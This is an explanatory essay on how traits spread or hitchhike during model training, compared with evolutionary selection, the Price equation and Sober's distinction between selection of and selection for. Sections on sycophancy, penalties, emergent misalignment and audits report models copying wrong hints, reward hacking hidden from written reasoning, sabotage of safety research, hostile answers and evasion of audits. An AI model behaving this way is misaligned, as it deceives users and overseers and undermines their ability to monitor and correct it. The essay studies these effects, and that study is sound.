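Soubki and colleagues began with a model simple enough to calculate exactly, a table that stored a separate number for each of 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. The researchers assigned this trait at random but made it more or less common among high-quality actions.

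Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The reward rose identically in every version because the researchers had changed only the trait. Removing the trait from an action would not change the action's reward, so the trait is what geneticists call a passenger.

The trait's rise also has a limit. Suppose it starts in half of the actions, its correlation with quality is 0.5 (before the researchers reduce the trait to a yes or no), and training ends with the model always choosing the best action for each prompt. The trait would appear in about 83% of choices and stay at that level, because selection would have nothing left to act on, just as a sweep ends when the driver reaches fixation.

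### Copying a hint

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question had four options and came with a user's suggestion, such as "My guess is B". The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the suggestion.

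To measure sycophancy, they wrote two versions of each of 512 new questions, with a different wrong suggestion in each. They recorded how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user had suggested it. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

After 100 updates, the models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Models whose suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time didn't, and neither did a model trained without suggestions. Soubki and colleagues interpret this as hitchhiking because the reward depended only on correctness.

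But copying earned reward. The model could write at most 16 tokens, so it had little room to work out the sum. If it couldn't do the sum, its choices were to copy the suggestion, to pick one of the other three options, or to guess among all four, which is right 25% of the time:

| Suggestion is right | Reward for copying it | Reward for picking another option | Copied wrong suggestions after training? |
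|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | No |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | No |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | Almost always |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | Almost always |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | Almost always |

The model learned to copy in exactly the versions where copying beat chance. In the 50% version, copying earned twice the reward of guessing. Preventing the model from copying would have lowered its training score, so copying is a shortcut, like using the grass to identify a cow. Copying helped cause the reward, unlike the trait in the table of actions.

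If this explanation is right, a model that gets 80% of the sums right unaided shouldn't learn to copy suggestions that are right half the time, because copying would lower its reward. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't show whether the threshold rises with ability. When the suggestions were right 10% of the time, avoiding them would have earned more reward than guessing, but the model showed little sign of learning to do so, perhaps because the gain was only five percentage points.

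### Features inside the network

A trait can also be part of the network's internal activity. Soubki and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activity in one layer as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 32,768 features, the researchers chose the five that, before training, correlated most positively with right answers to school mathematics problems, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with a correlation near zero.

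They then trained the model on such problems for 20 updates, changing only the layers after the one they were measuring. The same text therefore always produced the same feature scores, so the transmission term was zero. Features that correlated positively with reward generally became stronger, and those that correlated negatively became weaker. Most of this change happened in the first three to five updates, although the share of right answers kept rising, from 16% to 63% over the run. For the ten features that correlated with reward, the changes calculated from the selection term had a 0.98 correlation with the measured changes.

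When the researchers trained all the layers, transmission mattered too. One feature was more common in answers that training reinforced, so selection raised its average by about 0.10 in the first three steps. But the network's response to the same text weakened, which lowered the average by about 0.15, so the feature became weaker overall.

The five neutral features mostly stayed near their starting levels. In two of the runs that trained every layer, though, two of them fell by 0.04 to 0.06 through selection alone, which is more than measurement error explains. The features that correlated with reward moved by 0.10 to 0.85. A network doesn't store each answer separately as the table did, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others, and a trait can shift a little without correlating with reward. The researchers had also measured the initial correlations across all questions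 together, while GRPO compares answers within a question, so a feature that was neutral overall may still have correlated with reward within questions.

Nobody knows what these features represent, so they could be drivers or passengers. A feature that responds to careful working, for instance, might help the model get the answer right. To find out, researchers could suppress a feature and check whether the model gets fewer answers right.

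### An identity can't fail

The correlation of 0.98 confirms that the researchers sampled enough answers and made no mistakes, but it doesn't test a theory of what training will do. They calculated *ω* from the models before and after the step, so the Price equation holds by arithmetic for any change. It would have fitted just as well if they had replaced training with small random changes to the parameters.

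Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the equation as an accounting tool. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) likewise calls it an accounting correspondence in its general form. Using the equation to compare learning with evolution isn't new either, since *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) had already applied it to a range of learning algorithms. The equation is true of every changing population, so it can't show that two populations change by the same mechanism.

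Their definition of a hitchhiker is broader than the geneticists'. It would even include a model checking its work when the reward depends only on the final answer, although checking makes the answer right.

### Forecasting what training will spread

A real test has to predict the change before training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for edits to reward models. Developers often find that a reward model overvalues some feature, such as bold text, and edit the model to fix this, but they learn what the edit does only after an expensive training run.

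Their forecast uses the small-step formula from above. Let Δ*r* be an answer's score from the edited reward model minus its score from the old one. The forecast is

change in feature ≈ *κ* × Cov(feature, Δ*r*),

where the covariance is among answers to the same prompt and *κ* is a constant that reflects the step size and the number of steps. It requires only a sample of the current model's answers, scored by both reward models.

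The researchers built eight reward models edited to place a higher or lower value on four features: headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. They also built a control with the values unchanged. After fixing all their forecasts, they trained six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against each of the nine reward models for 200 steps.

Two of the edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, and a rule set in advance excluded them from the main analysis. The other six edits, each measured on four features, gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same direction for all six starting models, and all 20 directions were right. The forecast explained 82% of the variation in the size of the changes in headings, list markers and length. Including the two excluded edits would have raised this to 83%.

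The researchers fitted *κ* for each feature after the runs, so the 82% isn't a pure forecast. They therefore repeated the test with three ordinary upgrades to the reward model, such as training it on more data, using the *κ* values from the earlier runs. The forecast got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the sizes.

They also tried deleting a feature from an answer, recording how much the score drops, and using the covariances between features to work out how all of them should change. The drop in score is like a selection gradient, since everything else in the answer stays the same. This method also got the 20 directions right but explained only 50% of the sizes. For length it explained only 7%, compared with 84% for the covariance with Δ*r*. Nobody can delete length from an answer, so length had no value of its own in the calculation, although the edited reward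 models gave higher scores to longer answers. Biologists have the same problem when they leave out a trait that affects survival.

The experiment also showed something close to true hitchhiking. Raising the value of headings made list markers more common, by 0.27 standard deviations after 20 to 30 steps, because answers with more headings tend to have more lists. By step 200 this effect had vanished, while the increase in headings had doubled. The weight on ground in the linear model of cows and camels rose and fell in a similar way. The explanation is uncertain here, because the reward model also gave less reward for lists in answers that already had headings.

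Wang and colleagues had less success in forecasting over-optimisation, in which a model's score from its reward model rises without a matching rise in quality. They measured it as the gap between that score and the score from two stronger reward models. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on this gap closely matched the observed one (a rank correlation of 0.94). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The same reversal occurred with GRPO. A short trial run would have been just as misleading, because the observed ranking itself reversed, but the ordinary upgrades kept their order throughout.

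The likely reason is that a covariance describes the model's current answers, which training changes. In the two main edits that made headings less valuable, the model removed two to three times as many headings as the forecast implied. In a later test, the researchers recalculated the covariance 400 steps after a similar cut. With a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weaker penalty, the edited reward model now favoured formatting. The researchers suggest recalculating the covariance during training, which would detect such changes but wouldn't predict them.

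All of this evidence comes from small models and features that a simple program can count, but it shows that a trait's covariance with reward can predict whether the trait will spread over a few hundred steps.

### Penalising the trait

If a trait spreads because it correlates with reward, the obvious remedy is to subtract something for it. Soubki and colleagues suggest

new reward = task reward − *λ* × *s*,

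where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. They didn't test it, but the examples above give an idea of how it would work.

Penalizing a passenger trait works well and only modestly slows learning. In the model that gave compliments in 30% of its answers, the covariance between compliments and correctness is 0.08 and the variance of compliments is 0.21, so a penalty of 0.08/0.21, or 0.38, brings the push on compliments to zero. The penalty also lowers the reward for right answers with compliments, so the model improves at arithmetic about 13% more slowly for the same step size.

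A shortcut is harder to penalise. Suppose the suggestions are right half the time and the model loses *λ* whenever it agrees with the user. Copying earns 0.5 − *λ* on average, and choosing another option at random earns 0.17. A model that can't do the sums should therefore copy if *λ* is below one third and avoid the user's suggestion if *λ* is above one third, even though the suggestion is the most likely answer. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem in the reward models they tested, where attempts to remove a preference for long responses left several models preferring short ones.

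The model didn't learn to copy suggestions when the data was changed so that they were right 25% of the time. With four options, that is no better than chance, so the suggestions carried no information about the answer.

Penalties can also make answers worse overall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a penalty on length produced answers that judges rated below those from training with no correction. An alternative is to have a better judge audit a random sample of answers. Its score replaces the usual one, minus a fine if the usual reward model had overrated the answer by a large margin. This doesn't require anyone to name the trait in advance. With the same average fine, auditing 20% of answers instead of 2% raised the rate at which judges preferred the model's answers by about four percentage points.

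Auditing only suspicious answers was no more efficient than auditing at random. Slightly more answers than expected also fell just below the level of suspicion that triggered an audit, an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits. A penalty on what a model writes can fail in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which pressure reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. That pressure cut the model's use of words about reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the task) by 61%, while the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

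## Can a trait spread to settings where it was never rewarded?

Rewards apply only to the answers a model gives during training, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes one kind of answer more likely can also change its answers to prompts that were not used in training. The Price equation still holds for those prompts, but they have no rewards that could explain why the probabilities changed.

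### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit grew in later models.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's goblin mentions to Nerdy, a personality users could select whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere.

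OpenAI had used a special reward to teach its models the Nerdy personality. It compared answers to the same problem and found that in 76.2% of the datasets, the reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly been rewarding creature metaphors. So within the Nerdy setting, the word was a driver. The comparison can't show how much of the extra reward came from the word rather than from other playful touches in the same answer. Deleting the word and scoring the answer again would show that.

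The reward applied only in training with the Nerdy prompt. Yet as goblins became more common under that prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 0.7 to a rare token's score roughly doubles its probability, whether it started at one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Training that raised the word's score by about the same amount with and without the prompt would therefore produce this pattern.

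OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through reused training data:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
3. The model writes about goblins more often.
4. Developers use the model's answers as examples for later training.
5. The model becomes still more likely to mention goblins.

In the fourth step, the trait no longer needs a reward, because training on examples teaches a model to reproduce the whole answer, including any mention of goblins. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality, and it also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4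 did.

The trait can spread without any such loop. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on answers that always included the word "goblin". Every example had the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), "You are a helpful assistant". The trained model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts.

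How far a behaviour spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviours and measured how much each prompt changed the network's internal activity compared with having no special instructions. The more a prompt changed this activity, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1-8B). They suggest that a model's default character influences its answers under every prompt, so training that changes this character affects all of those answers.

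Earlier training also affects how far a trait spreads. Models that learned about goblins under a distinctive prompt mentioned them 63.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than elsewhere. For models that had already received goblin training without a system prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. OpenAI's models go through many rounds of training, which may help explain why a reward for one personality affected the others.

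### Insecure code and hostile answers

The goblins were the same behaviour in a new place, whereas in emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds. In the best-known case, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

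*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the size of the effect depends on the questions. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, and 6%, the fairer estimate, on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs. Those two each had over 200 billion parameters. One was DeepSeek-V3.1, which they asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun.

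The models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training at the last checkpoint without significant misalignment kept 93% of their performance on the coding task on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) tried various learning schedules and found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results are compatible because a model whose training stops early probably hasn't fitted its data as closely.

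Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains this by proposing that a network learns to imitate many kinds of character as it learns to predict human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Under this account, someone who cheats on coding tasks may well be malicious in other ways, so training a model to cheat makes the assistant more likely to be a malicious character.

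This explanation suggests the strange remedy of asking the model to cheat, since cheating on request isn't a sign of malice. When Anthropic explicitly did so during training, the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same idea for training on examples. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. In GPT-4.1-mini, this cut misalignment from about 20% to about 3%, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. The models still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A prompt that mentioned code but not its flaws didn't help.

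Giving a model permission to hack works less reliably in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that it could trick. Under four test prompts, it tricked the grader in 42–55% of its answers after ordinary training and in 23–45% after training with a prompt that invited hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites work by Jose and Stastny in which documents presenting such hacks as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

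Researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list three rival explanations: a hidden character, the intent implied by the data, and properties of the training process. Each has support from different models and data. The team trained eight open models on 13 datasets. Control models trained on the same prompts with harmless answers showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it.

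Superficial features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once, but the apparent reversal was largely due to differences in answer length.

### Preferences in number sequences

In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a preference from data that never mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

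1. A system prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second model, the student, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers without the cat prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

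Cloud and colleagues proved that this should happen when teacher and student start with the same parameters. Suppose a small change *d* to those parameters gives the teacher its preference. On any input, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about *J* × *d*, where *J* is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student trains to match those outputs under squared error, its first step is

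step = *η* × *J*ᵀ × *J* × *d*,

where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product of this step with *d* shows whether the student moves in the same direction as the teacher did:

*d* · step = *η* × |*J* × *d*|².

A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. It moves the student towards that change unless *d* has no effect on the outputs.

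For example, suppose a teacher model's liking for cats is *a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + 2*b*. Raising *a* and *b* by 0.1 each raises the teacher's liking for cats by 0.2 and its number by 0.3. If a student starts with the same wiring and learns to match the teacher's number, its *a* rises by 0.06 and its *b* by 0.12, so its liking for cats rises by 0.18. But if the student has a different starting point that makes its number *a* − 2*b*, learning the same increase of 0.3 raises *a* by 0.06 and lowers *b* by 0.12, so its liking for cats falls by 0.06.

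Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the starting point matters using small Pythia models. They counted a student as a success if it gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured how far the probability rose in the successful ones:

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median rise (percentage points) |
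|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect does not strictly require shared starting weights, but most of it depends on having the same model. In the best case where both differed, the probability still rose by 61.1 percentage points.

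The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student chose wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt from its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect when they trained all of the network's parameters instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find an effect when they trained all of a Pythia model's parameters, so subliminal learning doesn't always depend on LoRA.

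### Linkage or a shared cause?

Geneticists face a similar puzzle when selection on one trait also changes another. The two traits may depend on neighbouring genes (linkage), or a single gene may affect both (pleiotropy). *Pleiotropy or linkage?* (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021) explains that recombination can break up a combination of alleles at linked sites but can't separate two effects of one site.

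Random mating helps test why two traits are correlated. In a large population that mates at random, the association between two sites shrinks by a fraction *r*, the recombination rate, each generation, so a share (1 − *r*)ᵗ remains after *t* generations. *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects* notes that even a perfect correlation shrinks this way. After nine generations, 0.2% of the association remains between sites on different chromosomes, but 91% remains between sites one centimorgan apart. A correlation that survives may therefore come from pleiotropy or from very close linkage, like that between *pi21* and poor eating quality in rice.

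*Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* (Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía, 2012) describes a case in wild radish where nine generations of random mating left a correlation between traits unchanged, which points to pleiotropy. In similar tests in flies and in the wildflower *Silene*, the correlation did change, which points away from pleiotropy.

Dudycha and colleagues selected the largest and smallest clones of a water flea from four lakes, in two of which the animals reproduce sexually more often. If chance linkage caused the correlations between traits, they should have been weaker in those two lakes. If pleiotropy caused them, the frequency of sex should have made no difference. But selecting for size had a greater effect on reproductive output and adult growth in those two lakes. The researchers concluded instead that selection favours particular combinations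 of these traits, and that sex helps to create them.

For a trained network, the equivalent test is to keep the rewarded behaviour, break its correlation with the trait in the data, and check whether the trait still appears. Soubki and colleagues found that copying a user's hint disappears under this test, when the hints are right no more often than chance.

A system prompt used during training can sometimes separate traits that always appear together in the data. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always both in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. The prompt also made GPT-4.1 use capitals less, but it did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

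**Emergent misalignment gives a mixed result.** The coding examples contain no hostile conversations, so there is no correlation between insecure code and hostility to break. The code does come with apparent bad intent, which Betley and colleagues removed by having users ask for insecure code for educational purposes. The model then seemed to stay aligned. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

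Mixing in harmless data has a similar effect. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Separating the code from bad intent, or diluting it, therefore stops the misalignment from spreading everywhere, but it still appears when prompts contain cues from training.

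**Subliminal learning looks like a shared cause.** Filtering removes every mention of the teacher's preferred animal. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, and in OLMo models, 5–36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. The property of the numbers that carries the preference therefore varies between models.

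The link between the numbers and the animal preference is mostly in the network, where one change to the parameters affects both. A student with different starting weights usually doesn't learn the preference as well, though it should learn it about as well if any model could read the preference from the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this. Removing a single direction from the teacher's internal activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer, and adding that direction to a model without the animal prompt produced transfer.

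**In small models, the goblins' spread also seems to have a shared cause, but nobody has published the test on OpenAI's models.** Zhao and colleagues trained their model with only one system prompt, so the data contained no correlation between goblins under that prompt and goblins elsewhere. The spread must come from parameters that the settings share. The spread is still avoidable. When they penalised the model for changing the answers it gave without a system prompt, goblins appeared in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and only 4.5% under others.

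Khursheed and colleagues saw a similar separation when they rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the originals. Seriously harmful answers to the maths versions rose from 8% to 82%, but answers to the plain requests barely changed. These penalties are closer to selection than to recombination because they act directly against the side effect. The result shows that the network can learn one behaviour without the other, much as a breeder might find a version of a gene that has only one of its two effects.

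OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the training data, but it reports no goblin rates for a model trained entirely after both changes. Even those rates wouldn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the old answers in the training data. That would require comparing a model trained without the reward but with the old answers to a model trained without either.

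## Is a spurious feature a hitchhiker or selected in its own right?

The experiments that separated passengers from shortcuts all changed one trait, left the rest alone and measured the score. They measure the difference between selection *of* a trait and selection *for* it, which the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober named in 1984. According to *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008), there is selection of a trait if individuals with it have a higher average fitness than those without it. There is selection for a trait if having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

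He explained the terms using his young son's toy, in a 1984 passage that the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls of different sizes and a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the disc above. When someone shakes it, the smallest balls fall to the bottom and the next smallest stop one level higher. Balls of the same size also happen to have the same colour, and the smallest are black. Shaking therefore sends the black balls to the bottom, so there is selection of both small balls and black balls. But there is selection only for smallness, because a ball's size determines whether it passes through a hole, and its colour has no effect.

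There is selection of both passengers and drivers, but selection for drivers only. The selection differential measures selection of a trait. The selection gradient is meant to measure selection for it, but does so only if the researchers have measured every other trait that matters.

### Traits that always occur together

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection cannot distinguish two traits that always occur together. Fodor had attacked the theory of natural selection in 2007 in the London Review of Books' *Why pigs don't have wings*, and the two developed the argument in Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). One of their examples is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out their argument in steps:

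1. If there was selection for pumping and not for thumping, then some claims about what would have happened in other circumstances must be true. For example, silent pumps would have spread, and thumping organs that pumped nothing would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if a mind does the selecting or if there are general laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
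4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the creature and its surroundings.

They concluded that there is never selection for one of the two traits and not for the other, except in breeding, because breeders can tell us what they were breeding for. Belyaev, for example, bred his foxes for tameness and got the floppy ears by accident.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, reviewing the book, replied that one of two traits can cause reproductive success while the other does nothing, and Sober made the same reply. Godfrey-Smith's *It Got Eaten* gives an example in which an animal's outer colour always goes with the colour of an internal part that nothing sees. Suppose 100 animals are brown outside and dark inside, and another 100 are pale in both places. Predators eat 10 of the brown animals and 30 of the pale ones. The share of brown animals rises from 50%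 to 56.25%, and so does the share with the dark internal part.

Both traits then have a selection differential of 0.0625. The equation *S* = *P* × *β* shows only that their two selection gradients add up to 0.25, so gradients of 0.25 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 0.25. But the predators saw only the outside of the animals, so selection acted only on the outer colour. An experimenter could confirm this by painting some of the animals.

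Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answered that they had never denied any of this. In an update for the paperback edition, they called it preposterous to say that there is no fact about which trait causes fitness. Their complaint was about the theory. They argued that natural selection can't run experiments or look inside an animal, so it responds only to correlations, and the two traits correlate equally with fitness. They added that the causal reply is circular, because if "there was selection for T" just means that T caused reproductive success, then it can't explain why T caused it.

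Biologists want to explain why T became common, and the circularity charge overlooks this. "T saved its carriers from predators, and their offspring inherited it" explains it without using the word "selection". Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point, that selection consists only of the ordinary facts of life, death and reproduction, so there is no further process that would have to detect which trait was responsible. Fodor had conceded something close to this about the toy, in a passage that Sober quotes in his 2008 paper, where he accepts that the mechanism settles which property the toy sorts for.

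Step 4 is weak too. Sober's counterexample is Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If mating is random, sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, and males outnumber females, there is selection for producing daughters. This holds for any species that meets those conditions. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini may be right that laws covering every trait would need a separate term for each kind of creature and environment, but biologists don't need a law that general to explain a particular trait.

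Only one part of their argument survives, which is that if two traits always occur together, their frequencies change identically, so no record of those frequencies can show which trait drove the change.

### Features that always coincide

That fact causes more trouble in training than in nature. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. The linear model's loss then depends only on the sum of the weights on shape and ground, much as only the sum of the animals' gradients was fixed. The loss is zero for any pair of weights that adds up to 1.

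In the animal example, a fact outside the equation settled the split, because predators can see skin but not organs. Training has no counterpart to the predator. The loss compares the output with the target, so a correct output counts the same whether it came from the grass or the shape. Strengthening either weight from zero lowers the loss, so there is selection for using each feature. Shape is the core feature because of facts about cows, and those facts affect the loss only if some training photographs reflect them.

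Developers may want a shape detector, but their intention has no effect unless it changes the data, the loss or the network. Similarly, breeders who wanted only the *Tm-2* gene in their tomatoes sometimes got an entire arm of chromosome 9 with it.

When two features predict the label equally well, the design of the network and the scale of the features determine which one the network relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. The paper proves that linear networks are not biased towards the more available feature. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, always favour the more available of two equally predictive features.

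The result for linear networks seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which doubling the scale of the ground feature made the linear model rely on it more. The difference is probably that the features in the proof are noisy, so neither always matches the label. The data then determine the best weights, and a linear model can make up for a feature's small scale with a larger weight. When two features always agree, the data don't require that larger weight.

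Unlike predictivity, which is easy to measure, availability is hard even to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several proposed definitions. Available features might be those that vary slowly across inputs, those with the shortest description, or those that a linear readout can already find in an untrained network. The paper itself uses parities and treats a parity of fewer inputs as more available.

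*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) supports the proposal about untrained networks. The researchers used images that varied in shape, texture and colour, and controlled how often two of these went together. When two features predicted the label equally well, the network came to represent one of them more strongly, usually the one that was easier to read from the network before training. In another dataset, they fixed a hard feature's match with the label at 90% and varied an easy feature's match from 50% to 100%. In some cases the easy feature suppressed the hard one despite predicting the label less well, so its head start outweighed the hard feature's advantage in prediction.

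### Does hitchhiking have a counterpart in training?

Traits of whole answers can hitchhike in gradient training, but parameters can't, because a parameter that has no effect has a derivative of zero. In Soubki and colleagues' table of actions, a trait spread without affecting the reward, so there was selection of the trait but not selection for it. A LessWrong commenter's 2022 claim that hitchhiking is found only in evolution is therefore right about parameters but wrong about traits of whole answers.

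Another commenter guessed that chunks of a network might be carried along together, but only briefly and seldom. "Briefly" fits the extra list markers that came with headings, and the weight on ground in the linear model under squared error. Under the exponential loss, ground loses its influence far more slowly. "Seldom" was a guess about parameters, whereas a reward for a whole answer applies to all its parts at once, although the model's next answers can combine those parts differently.

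Soubki and colleagues say the same law governs hitchhiking in evolution and gradient training. The law is true, but in Sober's terms it is about selection *of* traits. It doesn't identify which traits were selected *for*, because the Price equation's covariance is the same whether a trait causes the reward or merely accompanies it. Soubki and colleagues also distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking by saying that the reward need not explicitly target a hitchhiking trait. That distinction depends on what the reward's designers aimed at, while selection *for* a trait depends on whether the trait earns the reward, as copying users' hints probably did.

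Trait hitchhiking has been proposed as another route to emergent misalignment. It could be one if hostile answers earned more reward for some reason other than their hostility. It doesn't explain the insecure-code case, because hostility didn't covary with anything in that training data.

### Is recombination the main difference?

An evolutionary biologist who compared gradient descent with conflict between genes concluded that the biggest difference is recombination, which has no direct counterpart in training. She starts from alleles that spread by biasing their own inheritance, such as the *t* haplotype in mice, a block of genes that kills sperm lacking it and protects sperm that carry it. The block spreads even though it harms the mice. Recombination would separate the poison from the antidote, and a chromosome with only the poison would kill the sperm that carried it, but an inversion,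 a stretch of chromosome that has flipped round, stops the block from recombining. Where genes are regularly shuffled, an allele doesn't keep the same neighbours, so it generally spreads only if it is useful in many combinations.

Hitchhiking can be limited without recombination. Networks train without it, yet at the level of parameters they have no more hitchhiking than sexual species do, because gradient descent credits each parameter separately. On the royal road, the hill-climber avoided hitchhiking with no recombination, while the genetic algorithm suffered from it even though it used recombination.

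The biologist has a point about features and traits of answers, though. Nothing in gradient descent itself breaks the correlation between grass and cows. Dropout, which switches off a random set of a network's units at each training step, resembles recombination in that no unit can depend on particular other units being active. But it only changes which units are active together, and the correlations in the data stay the same.

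The biologist also speculates that part of a network could resist updates, either because no gradient reaches it or because changing it would raise the loss. In the first case, the part consists of idle parameters, which don't change but don't spread either. In the second, the part helps keep the loss low, at least in the current network, so it isn't purely a hitchhiker.

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, provides a real case of stolen credit. It rated its own rules of thumb, and one rule got a very high rating by entering itself as the discoverer of other rules. This worked because Eurisko stored credit as a label that a rule could change. Gradient descent has no such label, because it recalculates each parameter's credit at every step.

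### Does training clear out what it doesn't need?

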